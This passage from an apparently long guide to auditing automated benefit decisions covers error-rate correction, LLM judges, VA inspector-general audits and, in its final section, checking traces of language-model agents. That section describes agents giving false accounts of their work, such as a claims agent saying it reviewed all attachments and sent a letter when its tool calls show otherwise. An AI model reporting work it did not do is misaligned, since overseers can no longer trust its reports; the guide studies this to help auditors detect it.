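The observed rate is made up of real errors that reviewers caught and right decisions that they wrongly marked:

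observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose the auditors mark 20 of the 400 closures wrong, an observed rate of 5%. If their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity is 98%, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. About 14 of the 400 closures were therefore wrong, and the auditors caught about 12 of them. The other eight they marked were correct. Across all 10,000 closures, the estimate falls from 500 errors to about 340.

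The correction can also raise the rate. The US tax authority estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting, measured in money rather than number of cases. If a claims reviewer missed half of all wrong closures, sensitivity would be 50%. With specificity still at 98%, the same observed 5% would be corrected to 6.3%.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the office needs a calibration set of cases whose right answers it has established more carefully, perhaps through a panel of senior staff. The set has to be fairly large. If reviewers mark 4 of 200 correct closures as wrong, their specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99.2%. Over that range, the corrected rate goes from zero to 4.7%, even before accounting for sampling error in the 400 closures audited.

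*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains more generally that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is close to zero, because the formula divides by that value. The value is exactly zero for a reviewer who marks files at random, and no correction can extract information from random marks.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate throughout. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for an automated judge, measured on 164 pairs, and uses these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists constant error rates among its assumptions. A claims office has more reason to worry about this assumption, because some faults may be much harder to see than others. If the auditors' viewing software also opens only the first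 attachment, their sensitivity to the attachment fault is zero, whatever sensitivity was measured on the calibration set.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read thousands of files for much less than human reviewers would cost, and developers widely use such models, called LLM judges, to grade the output of other AI systems. Some published results make these judges look accurate mainly because errors are rare. If 95% of decisions are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 95% of the time without catching any errors.

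Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an LLM judge with a detailed review of the same conversations. The conversations were between automatically generated test customers and an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate, which passes or fails each conversation, failed none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

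The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's basket or order confirmation. The scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. None affected the result, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores.

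So the zero was mostly due to a faulty setup around the judge, and a human reviewer using the same form and gate would have done no better. The notes don't prove that the judge was accurate either, since it wrote a note in 57% of conversations and some were probably false alarms. A claims office could make the same mistake with an LLM reviewer if its form had no box for "document present but unread".

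The review also needed checking. In the largest batch, reviewers suspected 147 problems, of which a sceptical second check confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22. Zhang and colleagues describe the review as human-in-the-loop, but they also say the second-stage verifier was "prompted" to refute each finding, so language models may have done some of the reviewing.

The correction formula cannot estimate the true error rate for a gate like this one. A reviewer that never marks anything wrong has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and any true error rate is possible.

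Where an LLM judge does catch a reasonable share of errors, an office can combine it with human reviewers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the judge's error rates measured on cases that people have labelled. An alternative in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, called PPI++, starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them:

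estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find 5% of the 400 sampled closures wrong, while the judge marks 8% of the same 400 wrong and 9% of all 10,000. The judge's higher rate across all the closures suggests the sample contained slightly too few errors. With the weight λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 5% + 0.5 × (9% − 8%) = 5.5%. λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards zero if the judge's marks are only weakly correlated with the human verdicts. A poor judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, but the office still has to pay people to read the sample.

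An office that changes its software should measure the judge's error rates again, because the new version's mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than the old version's.

### Checking the people who can overrule the software

A log can count how often staff override the software, but finding out whether the overrides were right takes an audit.

VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined cases in which staff who decide veterans' disability claims overrode their software. The software uses fixed rules to calculate ratings and display warnings, and staff can override it if they give a justification. The inspectors drew a stratified sample of 244 overrides from April to September 2024, which represented about 50,800.

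An estimated 9,900 overrides were either unwarranted or lacked a valid justification, with a 90% interval of roughly 7,200 to 12,500. About 5,200 were unwarranted. In the other 4,700, the staff member was right to override but did not adequately explain why. In one unwarranted case, a veteran received separate ratings for flat feet and for plantar fasciitis, both based on the same foot pain. The software had warned against counting a symptom twice, and the override led to an overpayment of about $3,700.

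All the errors were in two of the five types of override: those dismissing warnings about counting symptoms twice and those dismissing warnings about unnecessary re-examinations. VA OIG concluded that the estimated 24,100 overrides of the other types were warranted, but it had examined only 46 of them. Ten of those 46 represented about 11,400 overrides of a warning about benefits for housebound veterans. If a quarter of those 11,400 had been wrong, a sample of ten would still have had about a 6% chance of containing no errors.

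The count of 4,700 poor explanations depends on a standard that staff had never seen. The department had published no guidance on what a justification should contain, so the inspectors asked for a definition and were told that a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". The department agreed with the results. Still, the poor explanations reflect missing guidance at least as much as careless staff, and the 5,200 figure is the better measure of wrong overrides.

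The department's own checks had found about 56% of re-examination overrides accurate, but the inspectors found fault with 75%. For overrides of a calculator that sets disability percentages, the department found about 64% accurate, while the inspectors judged all 24 in their sample warranted. If the true share had been 64%, the chance of all 24 being warranted would be less than one in 40,000. The reviews may have covered different periods, but more likely "accurate" and "warranted" meant different things.

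Even the raw log's count was misleading. It held 56,120 overrides for the six months, but the inspectors estimated that about 5,400 of these were out of scope because they had no matching final decision. Some staff had reversed an override before finishing the claim. The department had stopped its routine reviews of overrides years earlier, and one regional office had more than 15,000 waiting for review.

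Overrides can also prevent wrong decisions when software is faulty. In Allegheny County, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, produced by a model trained on past cases. Some scores were wrong because of the fault described above. Fogliato and colleagues studied 10,946 reports from after the tool was introduced.

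Workers did pay attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the highest-risk cases, up from 65%, and 49% of other cases, down from 61%. But when the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would send the case for investigation were about 70% higher than for a correctly scored case, after adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation and other factors. Those investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family or to a reopened case, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to investigate.

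The fault did not affect cases at random, so some of the underscored cases were probably riskier in ways that the correct score did not capture. This makes it hard to say how much better the workers' judgement was than the tool's, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that they used other information instead of following the displayed score. Most wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and workers might have done worse with larger errors.

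The results were less reassuring when the tool wrongly displayed a flag that required a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigation. Workers investigated these cases more often, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The 41 cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but workers may have gone along with the flag to avoid the extra paperwork.

Doctors had discretion in the health-risk programme too, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the figure does not reflect the doctors' judgement alone. But it is much closer to the 17.7% among patients the score selected automatically than to the 46.5% in the fairer simulation. Call workers had heard the allegations themselves, whereas a doctor might know a patient well and still be unable to see that the score ranked thousands of other patients wrongly.

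An audit of the human step therefore has to sample accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones. In the claims office, reviewers override 1,600 of 20,000 recommendations a year, or 8%. Suppose auditors re-adjudicate 200 overrides and find 50 wrong, then re-adjudicate 200 accepted recommendations and find 10 wrong. The error rate is five times as high among overrides, but applying these rates to the full year gives 400 wrong overrides and 920 wrong acceptances, so an audit of overrides alone would miss most of the errors.

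## A full audit example: automated death-benefit decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

VA OIG, which examined the veterans' overrides, has also examined decisions that no staff member had seen. Its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims*, published on 30 April 2026, covers software that grants benefits to the families of dead veterans. The work was in substance an audit, although VA OIG calls it a review and followed the inspectors general's standards for inspections, not the Yellow Book.

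### What the software decides

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly, tax-free payment to the surviving spouse, children or parents of someone who died because of military service. The main question in most claims is whether the veteran died of a "service-connected" condition, one that the department accepts as caused or worsened by service.

The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies fixed rules. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces a letter to the family without human involvement. The software cannot refuse these claims. It passes any it cannot grant to staff, who gather evidence and decide them.

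Staff told VA OIG that the department began phasing in the automation in May 2020, but the department stated in its written comments that it started in November 2019.

### How the auditors chose 160 decisions

The team worked from October 2024 to January 2026. It started with a list of 8,488 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The list left out grants to families of veterans who were rated totally disabled when they died, and grants for deaths caused by the department's own medical treatment, because other sections of the law cover these.

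Early tests had suggested that claims involving hypertension (high blood pressure) were riskier, so the team divided the list into two strata and drew 80 decisions from each.

| Cause of death | Automated grants | Examined | Grants that each examined case represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypertension | 1,003 | 80 | About 12 |
| Any other | 7,485 | 80 | About 90 |

Some of the sampled decisions were outside the audit's scope, so the team replaced them from a small reserve. The team estimated that 369 of the 8,488 grants were out of scope, which left about 8,119.

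The team also compared the extracted data with file numbers, names, claim dates and claim types, and found no discrepancies. This is good evidence that the grants on the list were real, but not that the list was complete.

### What they found

VA OIG concluded that the evidence supported most of the grants. Almost all the decisions or letters nevertheless broke a legal or procedural requirement.

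| Fault | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 | Figure in VA OIG's main text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 | At least 8,000 |
| The decision lacked a full written explanation | 159 | 8,107 | At least 7,900 |
| The letter did not describe the evidence as required | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,000 |
| The letter did not state favourable findings | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,000 |
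| An internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | About 6,500 |
| The payment was wrong | 9 | 418 | At least 190 |

These faults differ greatly in importance. The order of an internal sheet does not affect anyone's payments. The department's manual required the full written explanation at the time, but dropped the requirement in March 2025, the same month that VA OIG presented its early results. Pension staff said that human claims processors had often written short explanations too. VA OIG did not sample staff decisions, so the audit cannot establish whether the software explained decisions less fully than staff did.

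More seriously, most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the software had relied on other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The law requires a summary of the evidence considered, and without one a family cannot tell whether the department read everything they sent.

A favourable finding is a formal conclusion in the claimant's favour, for example that the death was service-connected. Later decision-makers must accept it unless it was clearly and unmistakably wrong. A widow who receives the right payment loses nothing at first if her letter omits these findings, but she may need them if the department reopens her claim. The automated letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", which usually only referred families to a generic attachment about the law.

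The software made four kinds of payment errors: it granted benefits for a condition unrelated to service, did not verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out an allowance for a spouse who needed a caregiver.

One veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic lung disease, with heart failure and pulmonary hypertension as contributing conditions. None of these was service-connected, according to CCK Law's *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits*. But the veteran did have service-connected hypertension, as the disability attorney Claire Hillan Sosa explains in WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*. Pulmonary hypertension, which affects the arteries of the lungs, is a different condition, and only a medical opinion could have linked the two. The software apparently treated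 them as the same. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that the software took two days to approve payments totalling $22,692.

To find out whether the problems had continued, the team examined another 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. Twenty cases are enough to detect a fault that affects almost every letter, but they are much less informative about payments. If 5% of payments were still wrong, a sample of 20 would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no payment errors.

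### Why 418 became "at least 190"

The nine payment errors project to 418 decisions, or about 5% of the grants, with a 90% interval of 124 to 713. VA OIG wrote in its main text that at least 190 decisions, or at least 2%, had payment errors, but it did not report the estimate or the interval there.

VA OIG explains that the estimate is "highly variable" because so few sampled cases had payment errors. Outside the hypertension group, each error represents about 90 decisions, so one more or one fewer error would have changed the estimate by about 90.

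The unrounded figure, 189, is higher than the two-sided 90% interval's lower limit of 124 because 189 is a one-tailed 90% limit. The two-sided interval allows a 5% chance that its lower limit is above the true number and a 5% chance that its upper limit is below it. With no upper limit to allow for, the one-tailed limit has a 10% chance of being too high. VA OIG therefore used the less cautious of its two lower limits, though it was still less than half the best estimate.

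It treated the money in the same way.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval | One-tailed lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions with payment errors | 418 | 124 to 713 | 189 |
| Improper payments | $6.7 million | $1.6 million to $11.8 million | $2.7 million |

Auditors who accuse an organisation of paying people wrongly have good reason to publish a lower limit on the amount. The organisation cannot easily argue that the true figure is smaller, and a fault that is worth repairing at $2.7 million would still be worth repairing if the figure were $6.7 million.

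The drawback is that people soon treat the lower limit as the estimate. VA OIG's web page for the audit describes "an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments", although its estimate was about two and a half times as large. If the department searched its past grants for payment errors and stopped after finding 190, it could easily leave more than half of them uncorrected. The estimate of 418, with its interval, is more useful for planning corrections.

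### What the department's own checks had missed

The department's staff already reviewed the quality of automated decisions after each system update, when they noticed a trend, and under a standing quality programme for automation. During the 12 months that VA OIG examined, the reviews prompted by updates and trends led to no recommendations for improving the software.

The standing programme's checklist for automated decisions differed from the department's checklist for claims that staff decide. Reviewers of staff decisions had to check whether the summary of evidence was complete and whether staff had developed and researched the claim properly. Reviewers of automated decisions checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. They did not have to check whether the letter contained favourable findings, or whether the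 decision listed the evidence with its form numbers and dates.

A reviewer could therefore have followed the automation checklist and still passed a letter that broke the law. The department's chief of policy and procedures confirmed that the manual applies to both automated and staff decisions unless it specifies otherwise.

An analyst had reported the missing evidence years earlier, in April 2020, noting in the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The pension service closed the ticket that month without taking action. It reasoned that the decision and the letter together met the legal duty, because the decision would list the death certificate and the letter would list the application. VA OIG disagreed, partly because the letters used vague entries such as "The application", without the required form number or date of receipt.

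The closed ticket probably made the fault harder to find again, because anyone who searched the system would have seen a resolved problem. The pension service had both written the software's rules and decided whether they met the law, so nobody outside the service tested its reasoning until the audit.

Regular reviews did find a similar fault in burial claims, which the department's pension automation also handles, but the department was slow to repair it. According to VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025), the department's quality team reported in October 2022 that the software was sending letters with no decision on the cost of transporting the body. The team reported the fault again in October 2023 and noted that a repair had priority, but the repair was still pending in December 2024. Pension staff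 had to compete with other parts of the department for programmers' time, and the department set priorities each quarter.

### The department's objections

In its formal response of March 2026, the department said its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not require them to be in the decision rather than the letter.

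VA OIG did not answer this argument directly, but replied that the department's pension quality staff had agreed with the errors it identified. The legal argument is weak on favourable findings. It might justify a short list, or a list in only one of the two documents, but a generic attachment contains no finding about the particular family. The department has a better case that some other faults, such as the order of the internal sheet, were purely procedural, and VA OIG classed them that way too.

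The department also had "significant concerns" about the hypertension sample. It asked how VA OIG had determined that these claims were more prone to error, and how the two groups compared. VA OIG replied that it had not concluded this. It had sampled more hypertension claims to test an early suspicion, then weighted the results. It had explained the method to the department's chief of quality sampling at the start, and the department had raised no concerns until its formal comments.

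VA OIG is right that the extra hypertension cases did not distort its estimates. But the department's question about how the groups compared was reasonable, because the answer could help it improve the rules. VA OIG did not publish the comparison, but readers can work it out from its other figures.

All 160 decisions failed the evidence test, which projects to 8,119. All but one failed the test for a full explanation, which projects to 8,107. The one that passed must therefore represent 12 decisions, so it came from the hypertension group. Eighty hypertension cases at 12 each represent 960 decisions, which leaves 7,159 for the other 80 cases, or about 89.5 each. Only one split of the nine payment errors then gives the published total:

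5 × 12 + 4 × 89.5 = 418.

The payment was wrong in five of the 80 hypertension cases and four of the 80 others. A difference of one case could easily be due to chance, so the audit gives almost no support to the early suspicion about hypertension.

In October 2026 the department objected to a different VA OIG sample, which covered staff decisions about painful scars. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports that the department complained that the auditors had examined only 130 of about 47,300 decisions, or 0.27%. This is a poor objection, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains, not on its share of the total (see "Choosing which cases to audit"). The department also divided the seven payment errors in the sample by all 47,300 decisions to get a rate of 0.015%, which treats every unexamined decision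 as correct. The payment error rate in the sample was 5.4% (seven of 130).

Its objection about checklists is stronger. The department agreed to revise the automation checklist but rejected making it identical to the one for staff decisions, which exists partly to catch variation between people. VA OIG replied that it had asked only for a checklist that could identify unlawful decisions and letters, not for identical checklists.

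The department is right that fixed rules tend to repeat the same mistake. If 98% of decisions share a fault, there is a 0.04% chance that two decisions drawn at random will both be free of it. A lawyer who read two or three decisions carefully would almost certainly have found the missing evidence. This justifies reading fewer decisions, but not checking fewer legal requirements. The argument is also weaker for a learned model that writes its own letters, because the model might omit favourable findings from some letters and include them in others.

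The last dispute was over what the department told Congress. The PACT Act, a 2022 law on veterans' benefits, required the department to submit a plan for modernising its computer systems and to describe how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA OIG found that the department did not disclose, in the plan or its supplement, that software was granting some death benefits with no human involved.

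The department's lawyers had advised in August 2022 that the word "should" made these principles aspirational and that the law would not prevent automatic payment of certain survivor benefits. That may well be correct, but it mostly addresses whether the department was free to automate the whole process. Congress had still asked it to explain how its plans fitted the principles.

### Two mistakes in reading the results

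The article on WHQR's site first appeared at Public Radio East in June 2026, under a headline claiming that a glitch had "ruined" 98% of survivors' claims. The 98% presumably comes from dividing VA OIG's lower limit of about 8,000 faulty decisions by the total of about 8,100. That is the share of decisions with defective paperwork. Most of these families were entitled to the benefit, and the best estimate is that about 95% of the grants had no payment error.

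WHQR also applies the 98% to letters that lacked favourable findings or a proper summary of evidence, but VA OIG estimated about 88% for letters without favourable findings. Both WHQR and Nieberg describe the whole $2.7 million as overpayments, but the figure includes underpayments, such as missing caregiver allowances.

The audit does not show whether the software harmed people who were entitled to the benefit but did not get it promptly, because the investigators drew every case from a list of grants. Nieberg writes that they found no examples of inaccurate denials, but a sample of grants could not have included any. The software passes claims to staff instead of refusing them, so its likely error against entitled people is to pass on a claim that it should have granted. The family then waits longer, and staff may wrongly refuse the claim.

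To look for this, auditors would have to sample the claims that the software passed to staff and check whether each one really failed a rule. They could then follow the wrongly diverted claims to see how long the families waited and whether they were paid.

VA OIG's audit of burial claims shows how a different sample can reveal faults that a sample of grants would miss. The software can decide burial and plot allowances, but it cannot read an itemised funeral bill, so it is supposed to send claims for transport costs to staff. The auditors sampled 150 claims that the software had completed, all with a claimant eligible for benefits and a funeral bill on file. The bills gave the auditors evidence that the software had not used.

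They estimated that 83% of 12,500 such claims contained an error and that 16% resulted in underpayments, worth about $1.9 million in total. Three kinds of transport error were common, and some claims had more than one:

- In about 4,000 claims, the software refused transport costs that it should have referred to staff. Staff had corrected these before the auditors looked.
- In about 1,300 claims, the department never reimbursed transport costs, which left families about $743,000 short.
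- In about 4,700 claims, nobody made a decision on transport, and the letter did not mention it.

Many of the wrongful refusals followed a change in the law. Congress had widened eligibility from 5 January 2023, but the pension service did not understand the full effect until the department's lawyers explained it that March. The software began sending the affected claims to staff in August. The department then reviewed about 5,600 earlier claims and resolved the last of them in February 2024.

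The auditors also found about 900 claims where the family had ticked "no" to transport expenses but attached a bill that included them. One passage in the department's manual supported payment and another required refusal. The software used the ticked answer and refused to pay these expenses, but a manager at the processing centre said they would have paid. The department did not accept that the refusals were errors under the policy then in force, but it agreed to rewrite the policy.

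Even this sample excluded every claim that the software had handed over entirely to staff. As of November 2024, the software could remove a burial claim from automated processing for any of 98 reasons. Neither audit tested whether the software removed claims only when one of those reasons applied.

### The three recommendations

VA OIG made three recommendations in the death-benefit audit. Their status on 25 August 2026 was as follows.

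| Recommendation | Department's response | Department's target date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make automated decisions and letters comply fully with the law and the manual | Agreed in part | 31 October 2026 | Open |
| Revise the checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as staff decisions | Agreed | 30 April 2026 | Closed as implemented on 8 July 2026 |
| Ask the department's lawyers whether the plan sent to Congress complied with the PACT Act, and correct it if necessary | Agreed in principle | 30 June 2026 | Closed as implemented on 8 July 2026 |

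The recommendation that would change what families receive is still open. The department planned to move to a new system, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and then make the repairs, which include better explanations, dates for the evidence, and updated favourable findings in the letters. VA OIG will close the recommendation when it is satisfied with the department's progress (see "Turning audit findings into changes in oversight"). A fairly small sample of letters from the new system would be enough to test the repairs to the paperwork, but checking whether payment errors had fallen below 5% would take a much larger one.

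## Auditing workflows run by language-model agents

The death-benefit software applied the same fixed rules to every claim. A workflow run by a language model is less predictable, so a fault can affect one claim and not the next, even if the two files are identical.

Suppose the claims office replaces its document check with an agent that receives a claim number and written instructions. The agent opens the file, reads documents, looks up the benefit rules, and then approves the claim, sends it to a reviewer or closes it. It chooses the order of these steps as it works, so it may read every attachment on one claim and skip one on the next.

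### What a trace holds

The agent acts through tool calls. In each call, the language model writes a structured request, such as "read attachment 2 of claim 61907", that names a tool and gives its arguments, the details the tool needs. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a trace as the sequence of tool calls in one run, followed by the model's final written response. Auditors need a fuller trace that also includes the agent's instructions, the result of each call, and any reasoning the model wrote. The trace of one claim can fill many pages, while ordinary log fields (see "What routine logs record and which failures they show") fit on a line or two.

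Some parts of a trace are better evidence than others. A document store's record that it delivered attachment 1 at 02:13 is good evidence that the agent received it. The model's statement "I reviewed all attachments" is weaker evidence because it comes from the same process that made the decision, and it may be false. The Singapore Consensus proposes logging rejected plans, which would help auditors see, for example, that the agent had considered sending a claim to a reviewer, although these plans are also the model's own account.

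### Explanations that do not match the work

A data agent turns a question into a database query, runs it and reports the answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query included them. The user sees a normal answer and has little reason to check.

One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from a public benchmark, using three sets of instructions. One set required the model to summarise its intended operations in prose before writing the query. The query ran for 83 questions, but the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary for only 67, so at least 16 of the queries that ran had an answer or a summary that did not match. There was no such gap when the model wrote the query directly or filled in a structured plan first.

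The paper's main measure is the share of correct answers that came from a faulty query. Depending on the instructions, the model answered 20 to 24 questions correctly, and the queries behind 11 to 13 of those answers failed a comparison with a reference query. The share is 46% to 59%, but with so few answers, the 95% intervals together span about 26% to 79%. The automatic checker also rejects some valid queries because they are written differently from the reference.

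The study shows that a correct answer can rest on an unsupported computation, but the rates it reports are weak evidence of how often this happens with benefit claims. In the claims office, an agent might correctly approve a claim after checking income for the wrong month. An audit that checked only the outcome would miss this mistake, which could lead the agent to wrongly deny the next claim.

### Identical cases, different routes

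Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so any differences came from the models. To compare the order of tools in two runs, the paper uses

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer run,

where "edits" is the smallest number of tools that someone would have to add, remove or replace to make the two sequences the same. Suppose one run lists the attachments, reads two of them and sets the claim's status, while another reads only one. The runs differ by one edit and the longer has four calls, so their similarity is 0.75.

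Across all 1,140 traces, the average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Tasks and models with more consistent tool sequences had correct results 90% of the time, compared with 61% for those with less consistent sequences. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan considers most of them harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

That result could mislead a claims office. Two runs might use the same tools in the same order, but one could set the claim's status to "approved" and the other to "closed". Their tool similarity would still be 1, because the decision is in an argument to the tool call. The office therefore has to compare the arguments that determine the outcome, and can ignore most of the others.

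In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model, ten identical runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with one or two sequences and 41% to 65% on questions with four or more. Some of this gap arose because harder questions cause both more variation and more mistakes.

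Neither study tested decisions about people, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so an office has to measure its own agent. It may also want to compare the text its runs produce, since two runs can use the same tools and still contradict each other. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on logical contradictions between runs, which also estimates future disagreement before a run has finished.

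### Silent failures in agent systems

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents failures in one working system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and alerts. Over eight weeks, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which the system failed while the automated indicators looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person discovered about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the output, while 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks kept passing through most of the incidents.

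In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake then put error messages where the model expected source material. The model used them to write an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models.) Something similar could happen in a claims office if an error message replaced the text of a medical certificate. The agent might write a plausible explanation of why the certificate was insufficient, and the log would show the claim as closed normally.

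Wu also checked whether the automated checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None of those checks could have fully caught an incident, though two could have given a partial warning. The checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu calls these daily checks an audit, but by the definitions used here they are monitoring. The result shows how monitoring catches known faults but misses new ones.

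The 70% figure is much less likely to hold for other systems. It is a rough estimate from one author, who also owns the system, and Claude, a language model, helped write both the incident reports and the paper. The figure could hardly have shown the tests to be effective, because it covers only silent incidents, and a fault the tests caught never became one. Most importantly, this owner reads the output closely and sets aside half an hour a week to look for problems, whereas nobody in the claims office reads the closed claims unless an audit includes them.

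*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines seven agent systems that write and repair code, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran the systems and obtained 1,030 usable traces. Security checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the ordinary tests. The researchers read these and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code worked but was insecure. In 82 of them, the agent had left out a necessary protection.

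Some of the systems included a reviewing agent, but it rarely flagged the problem. In one case, the planning agent did not specify which files a user was allowed to open, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking that it was complete. The researchers added no security instructions beyond those in the task, so a reviewing agent with an explicit list of requirements might do better.

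The 16.5% figure (170 of 1,030) is not a failure rate. The researchers chose some tasks specifically to find underrepresented kinds of failure, and they read only the flagged code, so they would have missed anything that both security checks missed. The study is more useful as a warning about completeness checks, because an agent can produce a valid status, a reason code and a well-written letter while skipping a legally required step.

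Faults can also arise between the agent and the model. Many organisations send requests through a gateway, software that distributes them among several companies' models. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five gateway failures, two of them silent. In the first silent failure, a test system kept conversation histories in a shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous sessions, but with 100, only about 28% of conversations kept their continuity, because parts of one conversation ended up in another. Every request still returned the standard code for success. In the second, a gateway gave several tool calls the same number, and the receiving software joined their arguments into one unusable string.

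Five entries are too few to show how common such failures are, and the mixed conversations occurred in the researchers' own test system. But an agent with the same fault could decide one person's claim using another person's details. If the office's trace recorded what the agent sent rather than what the model received, the trace would look correct. Auditors should therefore find out at what point in the workflow the office records its traces.

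### Auditing one agent-handled claim

Suppose an agent closes claim 61907 and writes this note: "I reviewed all attachments. The claimant did not provide a medical certificate. I closed the claim and sent a letter requesting one."

The auditor needs the agent's stated reason, the tool calls that the software executed, the original documents, and the current case record. The tool calls should come from the tools' own logs where possible. If the auditor copies them from the agent's summary, the comparison only checks the agent's account against itself.

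The auditor first decides the claim again from the original documents, without reading the note. In this example, the claimant uploaded a payslip and a valid medical certificate, so the closure was wrong. The auditor then lists the tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List attachments | Two files |
| 2 | Read attachment 1 | Text of the payslip |
| 3 | Set status to "closed as incomplete" | Done |
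| 4 | Send "missing document" letter | Failed, no postal address |

Next, the auditor takes each factual statement in the note and looks for evidence of it in the other three sources.

| Statement in the note | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I reviewed all attachments" | The tool calls show that the agent opened one of two | False |
| "The claimant did not provide a medical certificate" | The certificate is attachment 2 | False |
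| "I closed the claim" | The tool call succeeded and the case record says "closed" | True |
| "[I] sent a letter requesting one" | The tool call failed and the case record contains no letter | False |

An audit of the outcome alone would have found one wrong closure. This comparison also shows that the agent's notes are unreliable and that nobody told the claimant about the closure. The office would have to fix these problems separately, because making the agent read every attachment would not make it retry a failed letter.

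The auditor should also question empty results. In Wu's system, diagnostic tools returned nothing because the operating system had denied them access, and the system recorded this as normal for weeks. If step 1 had returned "no files", the auditor would need to check whether the file was empty or the tool lacked permission to open it.

Dutta and Moharir suggest having the agent commit to a structured plan before it sees the data. For a claim, the plan could list the rules to apply and require the agent to open every attachment. Software could then compare the plan with the tool calls, which is easier than checking prose. Their experiment did not test whether planning before seeing the data improves the results.

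### Rerunning the claim

The comparison shows what the agent did once. To find out whether it would do the same again, the office can rerun the claim several times under the same conditions.

1. Restore a copy of the file as it was when the agent made the decision.
2. Use the same model version, instructions and settings.
3. Connect the agent to test versions of the tools, so that it cannot change the live record, send letters or make payments.
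4. Reset the copy after every run. Mehta warns that runs are no longer independent if a tool changes data that later runs use. Otherwise, once the first rerun closes the claim, the second starts with a closed claim.
5. Record the route each time: the final destination of the claim and whether the agent completed each required step.

Differences in wording should not count as a change of route. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of final responses matched exactly.

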